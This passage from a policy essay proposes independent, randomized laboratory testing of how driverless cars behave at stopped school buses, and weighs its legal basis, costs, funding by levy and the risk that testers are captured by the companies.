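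Suppose a company predicts 1,008 clean stops. The laboratory runs 60 combinations, and the vehicle drives past the bus twice, both times at night with a truck in the way. The laboratory repeats each failed combination five times. The vehicle fails every repeat of one and stops on every repeat of the other. A court should accept the first as a violation, since anyone can reproduce it. The second would be hard to enforce under the Safety Act's objectivity requirement, but NHTSA would publish it and could use it to open a defect investigation.

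A car that completes sixty test runs without a failure could still have a failure rate of a few percent, so the scheme needs a second source of evidence. Many school buses already carry cameras that record drivers who pass illegally. If districts sent NHTSA the footage of driverless cars and the number of stops where one was present, the agency would have far more trials than any track could provide. Waymo could welcome this, because a good record at thousands of real buses would be more convincing than its own statistics.

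A laboratory could not rerun every test after each software update. NHTSA could instead run track tests on dates it picks at random, perhaps four times a year, so that any version might be tested. The company would still have to certify every version.

Much of this is legal because NHTSA already does something similar with ordinary cars. It buys vehicles from dealers, then chooses and pays private laboratories to check them against the standards. In this respect the American system is more independent than the European one. But NHTSA tests few vehicles, and only after they are on sale.

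Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Congress would have to change the law before a failed school bus test could stop an ordinary robotaxi from being deployed. For a vehicle that needs an exemption from federal safety standards, such as Zoox's, NHTSA could probably make passing the test a condition of the exemption now. Waymo's cars need no exemption and are not for sale, so NHTSA may also need clear legal authority to borrow one for testing.

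States have more freedom for now. California could probably require this test before it issues a driverless permit, and keep requiring it until a federal standard covered the same aspect of driving. NHTSA could also publish a rating before it has a standard, in which case it could keep the scenarios secret.

### Objections

A levy of less than five cents a mile could pay for independent testing. Suppose a track, crew and instruments cost $25,000 a day and allow 30 runs a day. Testing one competency with 60 runs, plus 12 repeats at a second laboratory, would take three days and cost $75,000. Testing 30 competencies four times a year would cost $9 million per developer, more than NHTSA is spending on its entire three-year research project for the driving standard. But if NHTSA drew five competencies at random for each round, without telling companies which, testing would cost $1.5 million a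 year per developer, or $9 million for six. Waymo alone drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the levy on its miles would cover all six.

Whether this is worth the money depends on how many crashes it would prevent, which nobody knows. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost of their system at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but they called the estimate tentative.

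*There are not enough experts.* NHTSA has lost almost a third of its staff since 2024, and ADS companies pay far more than the government. But track tests need less expertise than safety cases do, because a technician can measure whether a car stopped without knowing how its software works. Universities could do the repeat runs, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The agency would still need a few people who can write good tests and recognize bad ones, and it may have to pay them more.

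The ranges are public and the laboratory draws the combinations on the day of the test, so an employee would have little to leak. The laboratory measures the car from outside, so it does not need the company's code. Companies can fairly complain that the software version and video could tell rivals something, but any rival can already film a robotaxi in the street.

Requiring a test before sale would delay self-driving vehicles, and for a vehicle safer than human drivers, each month of delay could mean more deaths. Checks after sale would cause no delay. A reasonable compromise would be to test before a company first carries passengers without a driver and to check later versions while they are in service. If Congress wanted a deadline, it could require the laboratory to finish within 30 days and let NHTSA assign another if it didn't.

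The most serious objection is that companies would capture the testers too. Only a handful of laboratories may be able to run these tests, and most would like to work for developers. Two laboratories that keep checking each other can also learn to be lenient with each other. Duflo and colleagues had the same worry, and their two-year experiment was too short to rule it out. The three-year ban on work for developers would help, but it would also shrink the pool of laboratories, perhaps to universities and a few foreign test centers. Publishing how often each laboratory's results disagree with the repeat runs and the bus cameras would at least let others notice a problem.

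Giving the whole job to one public laboratory would remove the competition for customers that corrupted smog checks. But companies could then focus their lobbying on that laboratory, and Congress could cut its budget. Barahona and colleagues studied private firms that could lose a government contract, so their results offer limited support for a permanent public monopoly.

A levy per mile would solve most of the problem of cost for small companies. A fixed charge of $1.5 million a year would be negligible for Alphabet but painful for a start-up, and a large company might support the scheme for that reason. Under the levy, a newcomer that drove a million miles would pay less than $50,000. An independent test could also help newcomers. A start-up cannot prove its safety by driving hundreds of millions of miles, and cities and insurers have little reason to trust its own figures. In its first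 year, though, it could show them the results of sixty stops at a school bus, witnessed by a laboratory that it did not choose.
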